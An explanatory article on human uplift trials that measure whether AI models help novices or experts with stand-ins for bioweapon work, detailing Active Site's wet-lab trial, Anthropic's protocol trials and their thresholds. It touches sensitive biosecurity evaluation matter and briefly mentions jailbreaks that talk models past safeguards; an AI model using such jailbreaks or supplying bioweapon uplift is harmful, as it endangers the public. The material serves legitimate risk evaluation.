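# Human uplift trials for dangerous AI capabilities: what they measure, why they are slow, and how they fit release timelines

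## What is a human uplift trial?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with only ordinary tools such as web search. When the concern is misuse, the task is a harmless substitute for a dangerous one, such as routine laboratory work that requires the same skills as making a virus. Researchers took the design from medicine, where the randomised controlled trial is the standard way to test whether a drug works. Since about 2023 they have applied it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the results increasingly inform decisions about whether and how to release new models. However, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, observes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has only days or a few weeks between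 finishing a model and planning its release.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from having an AI system, so measuring it requires comparing performance with and without the system. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies or were running them. They define the method as measuring how much access to an AI system changes people's performance compared with what they would have managed without it. They also call the name a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for the gain from one model version to the next, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

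Testing a model alone doesn't show how well people will do with its help. In a medical trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a patient and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search. When the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and participants without them did better. The groups did about equally well on what the patient should do next.

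The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with a message that left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Across the whole trial, the models brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below what they achieved alone. Many participants who were shown the right answer then left it out of their final response. Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. About 34% of the conditions the models proposed were correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

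Laboratory work adds another way to fail, because a person can understand the advice and still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. During the pilot's design, an early version of the AI set-up kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

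The same pilot illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to credit the AI with something the person could have done anyway. Given two attempts, four of the five participants with ChatGPT completed the task. On its own that looks like powerful help. But three of the five with only the internet completed it too. (Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot cannot establish what either group would have managed unaided.)

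### The parts of a trial

Trials cannot recruit real threat actors, so researchers use stand-ins, often students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of someone planning an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far with physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran the trial in 2025, and participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants' skill with AI also matters. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher at an AI company who expected little uplift in a person who had never used such tools, and possibly much more in the same person after six months of learning. A trial therefore measures the model and its users together. Its results are fair evidence of what these people can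 do today, but weaker evidence of what people will be able to do with the model a few years after its release, which safety decisions often depend on.

The task is also a stand-in. Romero-Severson and colleagues want it to be safe above all, and next to be "resolving", meaning that few or none of the people without AI can finish it. If most of them can, there is no room for uplift to show. Their own task turned out to be too easy by this test. If a task is so hard that hardly anyone finishes it with or without AI, the trial has little statistical power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real effect. A single task also represents only one route to harm, and another interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

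*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are to one another and trusting a safe stand-in for a dangerous task only after it has predicted performance on closely similar tasks. This would be better than choosing tasks by intuition. Researchers would still have to judge whether results on the nearest safe task carry over to the dangerous one, because they cannot ethically run the dangerous task to check.

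The control arm of a trial is the group without the AI system being tested, and the trial measures what that system adds to the resources this group has. In misuse studies the control arm usually has the internet but no AI, though Paskov and colleagues found wide variation, with some studies also providing human experts or other software. An internet without AI is now slightly artificial. To create it, Active Site had to block AI tools on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Giving the control arm last year's model would instead measure what the new model adds to the old one, which may be closer to the decision a developer faces. But a series of such comparisons could show a small increase each time and miss the total increase, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem.

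Researchers assign participants to arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated and technically confident might choose the AI arm, and their success would look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment evens out differences between people, including ones nobody thought to measure, but only on average. With five people in an arm, as at Los Alamos, a single gifted participant can change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

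Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so their expectations of it can affect how they work, and no design fully removes this effect. Graders are easier to blind. At Active Site, two couriers collected the samples, and staff tested them in batches that mixed both arms, without knowing whose samples they were. Blinding matters most where grading involves judgement. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, for example, participants spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

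Before anyone starts work, researchers should also choose a primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they will judge the trial, and record it in a public registry. A trial produces dozens of measurements, such as time taken, attempts made, steps completed and scores on each part. If an AI system has no effect and the researchers make 20 independent comparisons, on average one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Registration stops them from presenting that one as the main result afterwards. It also stops a developer from choosing, once the results are in, a measure on which its model looks harmless.

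Participants in the AI arm often get a model with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company trains its models to give the public high-level insights on topics such as virology experiments, but to withhold details that a novice could misuse. A trial using such a model would mostly measure refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, that testing only safeguarded models can understate how dangerous a model may be once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of talking it past its protections. Anthropic therefore removed the safeguards for its 2025 trial, and Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The results show what a model could contribute if its protections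 failed, but not how often they would fail. Company policy can treat these questions separately. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold is not released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

### Two ways to state the result

Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% of people in the control arm complete a task and 3% of those with AI do, while on an easier task the figures are 40% and 60%. The absolute difference is the AI arm's rate minus the control arm's, which is 2 percentage points for the first task and 20 for the second. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, which is 3 for the first task and 1.5 for the second. The AI therefore helped ten times as much on the second task by the first measure, but half as much by the second measure. Both calculations are correct,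 so a headline that gives only one is incomplete.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. However, the control arm's success rate limits how high the ratio can go, which makes these comparisons less straightforward. If 40% of people succeed without AI, the ratio of success rates cannot exceed 2.5, however capable the system is. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, but on a task that 25% of the control arm can complete, the ratio cannot exceed 4.

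At the other end, if nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that AI has made possible what was impossible before, and would give it the closest scrutiny. That seems right if the true unaided success rate is zero, but in a small trial it may well not be. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a control arm of 50 would still record no successes about 36% of the time.

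Both measures also leave out how many people might try. If 1,000 untrained people attempted the first task and 20 trained people attempted the second, AI would raise the expected number of successes from 10 to 30 in the first group and from 8 to 12 in the second. The first group would have 20 extra successes and the second only 4, even though the absolute difference is far smaller for the first group. With equal numbers of people, the second group would have more extra successes. AI could also increase the number of people who try, by making a project that once looked hopeless seem feasible. A trial cannot measure this increase, because its organisers decide how many people take part.

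Some successes also matter more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and comparably equipped groups may gain little in relative terms because they are already highly capable. Yet even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with such a group's specialist staff and advanced infrastructure.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and AI acting alone

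Most safety testing involves no trial. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to the model alone and score the same way every time. METR cites one on which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Testers can easily rerun a benchmark on a new model, whereas a trial needs a new group of people. But a benchmark doesn't measure how well people use the model. To test whether this matters, Bean and colleagues gave their three models medical exam questions matched to the trial's scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Using another language model to simulate the participants did not fix the problem, because the simulated users did better than the real ones and varied less.

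In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful material out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the exercise usually stops once the material appears, before anyone has tried to use it, and that it rarely includes a comparison with what the same person could have found by ordinary search. An expert may rightly find a model's answer alarming, and a human uplift trial tests whether that answer would help a particular person get any further.

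A third kind of test has an AI system do the whole task by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include this condition, because a person using AI may only be passing on the AI's work. The medical trial shows that the person can also make the result worse. The comparison is harder to set up for physical laboratory work, because a language model can't handle materials by itself.

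### Novices and experts

Two fears motivate the biological and chemical trials. One is that AI will enable people without the relevant training to make a weapon that others already know how to make. The other is that it will help trained people make something new and worse. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a model policy for AI developers, lists both. Anthropic treats the production of novel weapons as a separate threat model and has separate capability thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

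Novices are the natural participants for studying the first fear, because the procedures already exist and the obstacle is practical skill. Researchers can also check a participant's product against a known standard. None of this applies to the second fear, which concerns expert teams doing novel research. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure because there is no finished example to compare it with. These studies also need closer oversight, since a successful one might itself produce something dangerous.

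There is good reason to doubt that results for novices hold for experts, or the reverse. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, while experts can discard the model's errors and build on the rest. In Bean's medical trial, members of the public gained nothing from their models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model got the leading diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two trials used different cases and questions, so training may not explain the whole difference in benefit. Still, the first trial's results would have been a poor guide to how well the students could do with a model.

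A few studies have recruited both experts and novices. OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 experts and 50 students, according to the comparison of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Active Site's trial, the largest in a laboratory, tested only novices.

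## How was the largest wet-lab trial run, and what did it find?

Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Over 39 four-hour sessions, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three central tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most partial measures, so the conclusions one draws from the trial depend on how much weight those measures deserve.

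### Participants and tasks

Active Site recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Hong and colleagues report that 81% were undergraduates and that half came from biological fields. Few had done much lab work, and 84% scored 10 or below on a questionnaire about practical experience, scored from 0 to 30. They were probably more able than the general public, since the 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm.

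The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and the primary endpoint was the share of people who succeeded at all three. Micropipetting was a warm-up, and RNA quantification was a measuring skill useful after the core sequence. The virus used does not cause disease.

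For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. Staff taught them laboratory safety but not how to use the equipment. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and pick them from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, within some limits. Everyone had to pass micropipetting, or spend ten days trying, before moving on. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and RNA quantification was not available until session 23.

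Scoring required little subjective judgment because staff used instruments to measure, for example, how many cells were alive, whether assembled DNA matched its target and how much virus a sample contained. Each core task had a threshold for success and an easier one, called a milestone, for partial progress.

### Keeping the arms apart

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the arm with AI access and 76 to the control arm. The assignment program used random numbers published by the US standards institute at times the team had registered beforehand, so nobody could secretly repeat the draw to get groups they preferred. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models, so that the arms would not differ in training.

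Participants worked on laptops and phones that Active Site supplied. Firewalls blocked AI for the control arm, but people in that arm could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and videos. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help. The AI arm had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the study.

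Firewalls could not stop participants from using AI at home. Participants were not allowed to study for the tasks outside sessions, and those in the control arm were asked about AI use in an exit survey. Of the 76 people in that arm, 65 said they had never used AI for the study, four admitted to using it at least once, and seven did not answer. Excluding the four did not change any of the conclusions.

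Active Site gave each participant two identities so that the people who scored the work would not know which arm it came from. Participants used a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", in daily life in the laboratory, and a secret, non-sequential code only when they handed in samples. Staff who had watched a participant work therefore could not identify that participant's samples. The two couriers who collected the samples did know the arms, but they had no part in designing the study, scoring the samples or analysing the data.

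### Criteria that changed

The team registered the primary endpoint before participants started. It registered a detailed analysis plan during the study, before the analysts knew who was in which arm. Four things changed along the way.

On the second day, because few people were passing micropipetting, the team added an easier milestone that let participants move on. Before anyone had submitted a sample, it also cut the amount of product required in molecular cloning to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplied kits could not reliably yield more. The most consequential change came after the laboratory work had ended, when the team lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. Hong and colleagues explain that they could give participants only small amounts of one starting material, so they reset the threshold to match what their own staff achieved.

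Virus production is part of the primary endpoint, so this change could have affected the main result. The team did not know which participants were in which arm when it made the change, so it could not have picked a threshold to favour one arm. But so few people finished the core sequence that even a neutral change could add a success or two to either arm.

The fourth change was to the statistical test. The registered test relies on an approximation that is unreliable when successes are rare, so the team replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which directly calculates the probability of each possible split of successes between the groups. Both tests were one-sided, so they could show that AI significantly improved participants' performance, but not that it significantly worsened it.

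### The registered results

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a P value of 0.759. Hong and colleagues therefore found no sign that AI raised the completion rate, but two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both a large decrease in the completion rate and a more than twofold increase.

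The absolute difference, which is easier to interpret, was minus 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about minus 10 to plus 7. So the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate, but it does suggest that AI did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the sequence in eight weeks. The team had planned for much higher success rates in both arms. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

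The secondary outcomes were the success rates on the four tasks after micropipetting. The table shows them alongside the primary endpoint and the warm-up task. The rounded percentages come from Active Site's summary, and the ratios and P values come from the paper by Hong and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
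| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding in the AI arm and 55.3% in the control arm. The analysis plan also called for a separate analysis of people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among these 128 people, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that is significant by the usual standard (risk ratio 1.28, P = 0.025).

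This result is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if a second trial found the same thing. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison, because those who leave one arm may differ from those who leave the other. The arms lost almost the same number, 13 and 12, so the bias is probably small. The number of comparisons is a bigger worry. There were four secondary outcomes, and a common correction for testing four outcomes would require a P value below 0.0125. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct because they considered each task to reflect a different skill. The test was also one-sided, and a two-sided version would give a P value of about 0.05.

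The AI arm was also faster at cell culture. Half of its participants had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm. The average time to success was about six days shorter in the AI arm (P = 0.02), counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period. Successful participants in the AI arm typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control arm. Hong and colleagues had planned the time comparison in advance but labelled it exploratory. They found no such advantage on the later tasks.

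The results for the milestones, which the team had also registered, were less clear. More people in the AI arm reached the milestones in cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), molecular cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA quantification (18.2% against 9.2%). Ten people in each arm reached the virus production milestone. Again, none of the differences was significant.

### Analyses chosen afterwards

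Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the team ran further analyses to learn more from the data. It chose these after seeing the results, so they are weaker evidence than the preregistered ones.

The most widely quoted figure, an improvement of about 1.4 times, comes from a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks. The model estimates a general skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an AI effect for each task. It also assumes that the effects of AI on the different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on the tasks with many. For example, the results for cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, help inform the estimate for virus production, where only 23 did.

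For a hypothetical new task similar to those in the trial, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The upper limit is coincidentally the same as the one for the primary endpoint, which was success on all three core tasks rather than on a single typical task.

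The statistical model also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence itself, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is above 1, even though the AI arm did slightly worse, because the other tasks pull the estimate up. Whether they should influence it depends on how similar the tasks are. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. If AI helps with one task but not with another that is just as necessary, averaging the two will overstate how much it helps with the whole sequence. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates but differed on the individual tasks, which is another reason to be careful with the 1.32.

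Hong and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion from the upper limit, that effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely for a typical task. This is probably the pooled analysis's most useful result, since it puts a rough ceiling on how much these models helped these novices.

The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, and 17 is the number of steps in the three core tasks.) A second Bayesian model estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

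The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Participants have to reach the third step of a task before the fourth, so an early lead for one arm can persist through every later step even if AI gives no further help. Some of the early steps are also easy to reach, such as reporting that one had started a task, or requesting materials, whether or not they were the right ones. In virus production, the list of steps replaces the registered milestone, on which the arms were level, with a lower threshold. The analysis supports the narrower claim that people with AI were more likely to get started and tended to get somewhat further. That could matter for misuse, since nobody can finish a task without starting it, but eight weeks was too short to tell whether the extra progress would have led more people to finish.

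### How people used the models

Participants in the AI arm sent the models an average of 23 messages a day. They searched the web less than the control arm but still watched many videos, and participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In molecular cloning, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one.

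Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much participants used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. Heavier use was associated with somewhat higher odds of success, but the interval ran from a 29% reduction in the odds to nearly a threefold increase, so the trial could easily have missed a real relationship. Nonverbal reasoning was a better predictor, with a score one standard deviation higher associated with almost twice the odds of success. The benefit of AI did not clearly differ between people with more and less experience of biology or of AI, though a trial of this size could detect only large differences.

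### What the trial left out

The nine people who completed the core sequence succeeded at three separate exercises, rather than making a virus from start to finish. For each exercise, Active Site supplied whatever an earlier stage would have produced, so participants never had to carry their own mistakes forward. Hong and colleagues designed the tasks this way for safety and acknowledge that it limits how far the results apply to a real project.

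Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some tasks, particularly molecular cloning. The trial therefore did not test whether AI would help with finding premises, buying equipment or obtaining restricted or suspicious items without attracting attention, all of which a real attempt would involve. In other respects, participants had it harder than a determined attacker might. They had 156 hours in total, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for advice.

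Results for the different tasks are hard to compare because people chose what to work on and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. More people in the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, so more of them could attempt virus production. Dividing the success rate for virus production by the rate for cell culture gives about 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm, which are the shares of those who passed cell culture that went on to produce the virus. This gap is narrower than the one between the overall virus production rates of 18% and 12%, so part of the apparent benefit in virus production may be a benefit in cell culture.

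Finally, the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, which is what went wrong in molecular cloning. They also expect people to get better at using AI. They therefore warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, which is the estimate a developer would most want when deciding whether to release a new model.

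### Who paid for it

Three organisations funded the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies; Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The companies behind the forum have an interest in the outcome, because a finding of large uplift could make their models harder to release.

Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the study's design but had no authority over its design or conduct. However, two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, had a say in whether the results were published. Each had one representative on a ten-member advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta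 and Amazon for help with designing and running the study.

None of this is unusual for research that needs access to models with their safeguards removed. The protections against influence are also better than in most company testing. The endpoint was on a public registry before the work began, an outside statistician controlled the assignment, and anyone can download the code and rerun the analysis. These measures cannot guard against influence over the design, such as the choice of tasks or the length of the study, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

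### Smaller wet-lab trials

The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, published in December 2025, gave participants a three-day task. The AI arm used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, with a feature for longer research. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time.

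After a second attempt, the totals for completing the steps were four and three. Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detecting the intended protein in the final sample, and one person in each arm finished the steps without producing a detectable amount, so the totals for success were three and two. Some participants also complained that the model's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

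Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but too few to measure it. They also argue that hypothesis testing doesn't suit uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would prefer to break a task into segments, record the mistakes people make in each and watch closely how they use the AI. Active Site's most informative findings concern where people got stuck, which partly supports this approach, but observation alone cannot replace a control arm.

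The earliest published wet-lab trial was a 2024 pilot by the AI developer Anthropic, described briefly in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but it was surprised by how well everyone did, including those without AI. It suggested that tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn by doing, may be less of an obstacle than many had thought.

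Results from eight people doing simple procedures cannot settle that question, and the results of Active Site's larger trial were mixed. More than half of the control arm managed cell culture using videos and web pages, although it was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. More than four out of five people in each arm failed at molecular cloning and at virus production. Anthropic's finding may hold for some laboratory skills but not others, including ones that a person making a virus would need.

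The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also studied how using models affects success at wet-lab tasks. It mentions this research in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and promises to release more of the results later. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". That alone doesn't establish uplift, because it leaves open how many novices would have succeeded without an LLM.

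UK AISI found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer reports that AI makes them almost five times more likely to succeed, but a ratio of odds overstates the ratio of success rates unless success is rare. Transformer also says that AISI tested this in a wet lab. The lab work AISI describes was a check on selected protocols, and the 4.7 does not measure how well novices could carry them out.

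As of early October 2026, no one, including AISI, had published results from a wet-lab uplift trial using models released that year. The best laboratory evidence on how AI helps novices still comes from models more than a year old. Active Site says it plans to repeat its study as models and users improve, and hopes to extend it to people with more training, such as PhD students.

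## What do trials with written tasks measure?

UK AISI's figure of 4.7 comes from a trial in which people wrote laboratory protocols. In written-task trials like this one, participants produce a plan, a protocol or a set of answers, and graders mark it. Nobody has to wait for cells to grow, so each person's part takes hours or days. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most 13 hours for its longest task, while Active Site gave participants 156 hours in the laboratory. Graders can also give partial credit, so even people who are nowhere near succeeding contribute to the result. This makes a difference between the arms easier to detect, but there can be a difference even when every plan in both arms would fail.

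### Two early trials

Two trials published in January 2024 found no clear uplift. In one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

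OpenAI's trial of 50 experts and 50 students compared using GPT-4 and the internet with using the internet alone. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials tested models that are several generations old, so they are of little use for judging current ones.

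### Anthropic's trial with novices

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report that a developer releases with a model to describe its tests. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter protections.

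Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials of this kind for having only 8 to 10 participants. In a group of eight, one person can move the average by at most 12.5 percentage points, so a single gifted participant could not have produced a 38-point gap. The trial is reasonable evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. It is weaker evidence of how much Opus 4 helped, because another eight or ten people might have produced a noticeably different ratio.

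### Expert protocols

Anthropic then gave a harder task to people with more training. In a trial reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, the list of points that graders look for. Ten people had a version of Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and eleven had only the internet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the people with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the internet-only group's average. Anthropic gives no confidence interval for this ratio.

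Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important sign of growing capability: a ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (errors serious enough to ruin the whole procedure) out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures, and the ratio was just under 2. It would have reached 2 if one member of the control group had scored about six percentage points lower. A threshold this sensitive to one person's score cannot distinguish a model that deserves concern from one that doesn't.

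The trial's average score can't be compared directly with the 0.498 averaged by people using the earlier Claude Opus 4, because they had two days to finish and the Opus 4.5 group had four. The extra days seem to have helped people without AI too. Dividing each AI group's average by its ratio to the control group's (1.82 for Opus 4) gives a control score of about 0.27 in the earlier trial and 0.34 in the later one. The AI group's score rose by about a third between the trials, and the control group's by about a quarter. Comparing each AI group with its own control group, as Anthropic did, largely corrects for the extra time and shows a much smaller improvement, from 1.82 to 1.97.

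Anthropic repeated the trial for two more models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The table uses the figures from each model's *System Card* (2026), published in February for Opus 4.6 and in April for Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because of its hacking abilities.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures (of 18) |
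|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | not given | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor. This could be because they had one less day, because the ten people in the group happened to be weaker, or because the model was less helpful for this task. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, so it is a poor way to rank models that are similar in capability.

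Mythos Preview did better. The twelve people who used it wrote significantly better protocols than the six people in the control group, and everyone had 16 hours to work. Anthropic compares the Mythos Preview users with ten people who had used Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 critical failures. It had already published that average in February, so it evidently did not form all the groups at the same time, and differences between the recruits in each round could account for part of the gap.

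### What a critical failure means

The rubric has 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates". Participants earn points for including the right details, so the score measures how much of a correct protocol they wrote. Each gate marks a place where, according to Anthropic, a mistake would guarantee that the whole procedure fails. A protocol with two critical failures is therefore as certain to fail, if followed exactly, as one with ten. It could still score high, because the missing details may be worth only a few of the 96 points.

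The number of failures still matters because it indicates how much someone would have to fix. A skilled person might notice and correct two errors, but would probably have to start again if there were ten. But a protocol with any critical failures would not work as written. None of the 12 people using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. Their best one had two critical failures, and all but two of their protocols had at least four. The best protocol written with Opus 4.6 also had two.

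If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, a group averaging 6.6 failures would produce a protocol with none about once in 3,700 attempts. A group averaging 4.3 would do so about once in 140 attempts, and a group averaging 1.8 about once in 7. In reality, someone who understands one part of the procedure probably understands others, so protocols with no failures would be more common than this. The calculation still shows why cutting the average from 6.6 to 4.3 can be real progress and yet leave nearly every protocol unworkable.

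It also helps in judging Anthropic's change to its threshold. In the Opus 4.6 card, the company lowered the number of failures that would count as notable from 4.5 to 1.8, saying that further analysis and expert advice had led it to a more representative figure. This made the threshold harder for a model to reach. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, few enough to meet the original threshold but far too many to meet the new one.

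The new threshold is easier to defend as a measure of whether protocols would work, since under the same assumptions an average of 4.5 would yield a flawless protocol only about once in 180 attempts. Anthropic had also warned in November that the original threshold was very cautious and might change, and it published the new one before the Mythos Preview results. But Anthropic had described 4.5 as a sign of increasing capability, not as the point at which protocols start to work. By that standard, the Mythos Preview results were the warning sign that Anthropic had originally planned to look for.

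Twelve people are also too few to show that success is rare. If one in five such biologists could write a flawless protocol with the model's help, there would still be about a 7% chance that a group of 12 included none of them. Every participant had at least two failures, which makes a rate of one in five less likely. But it would be very hard to rule out a rate of one in twenty, which would be alarming for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

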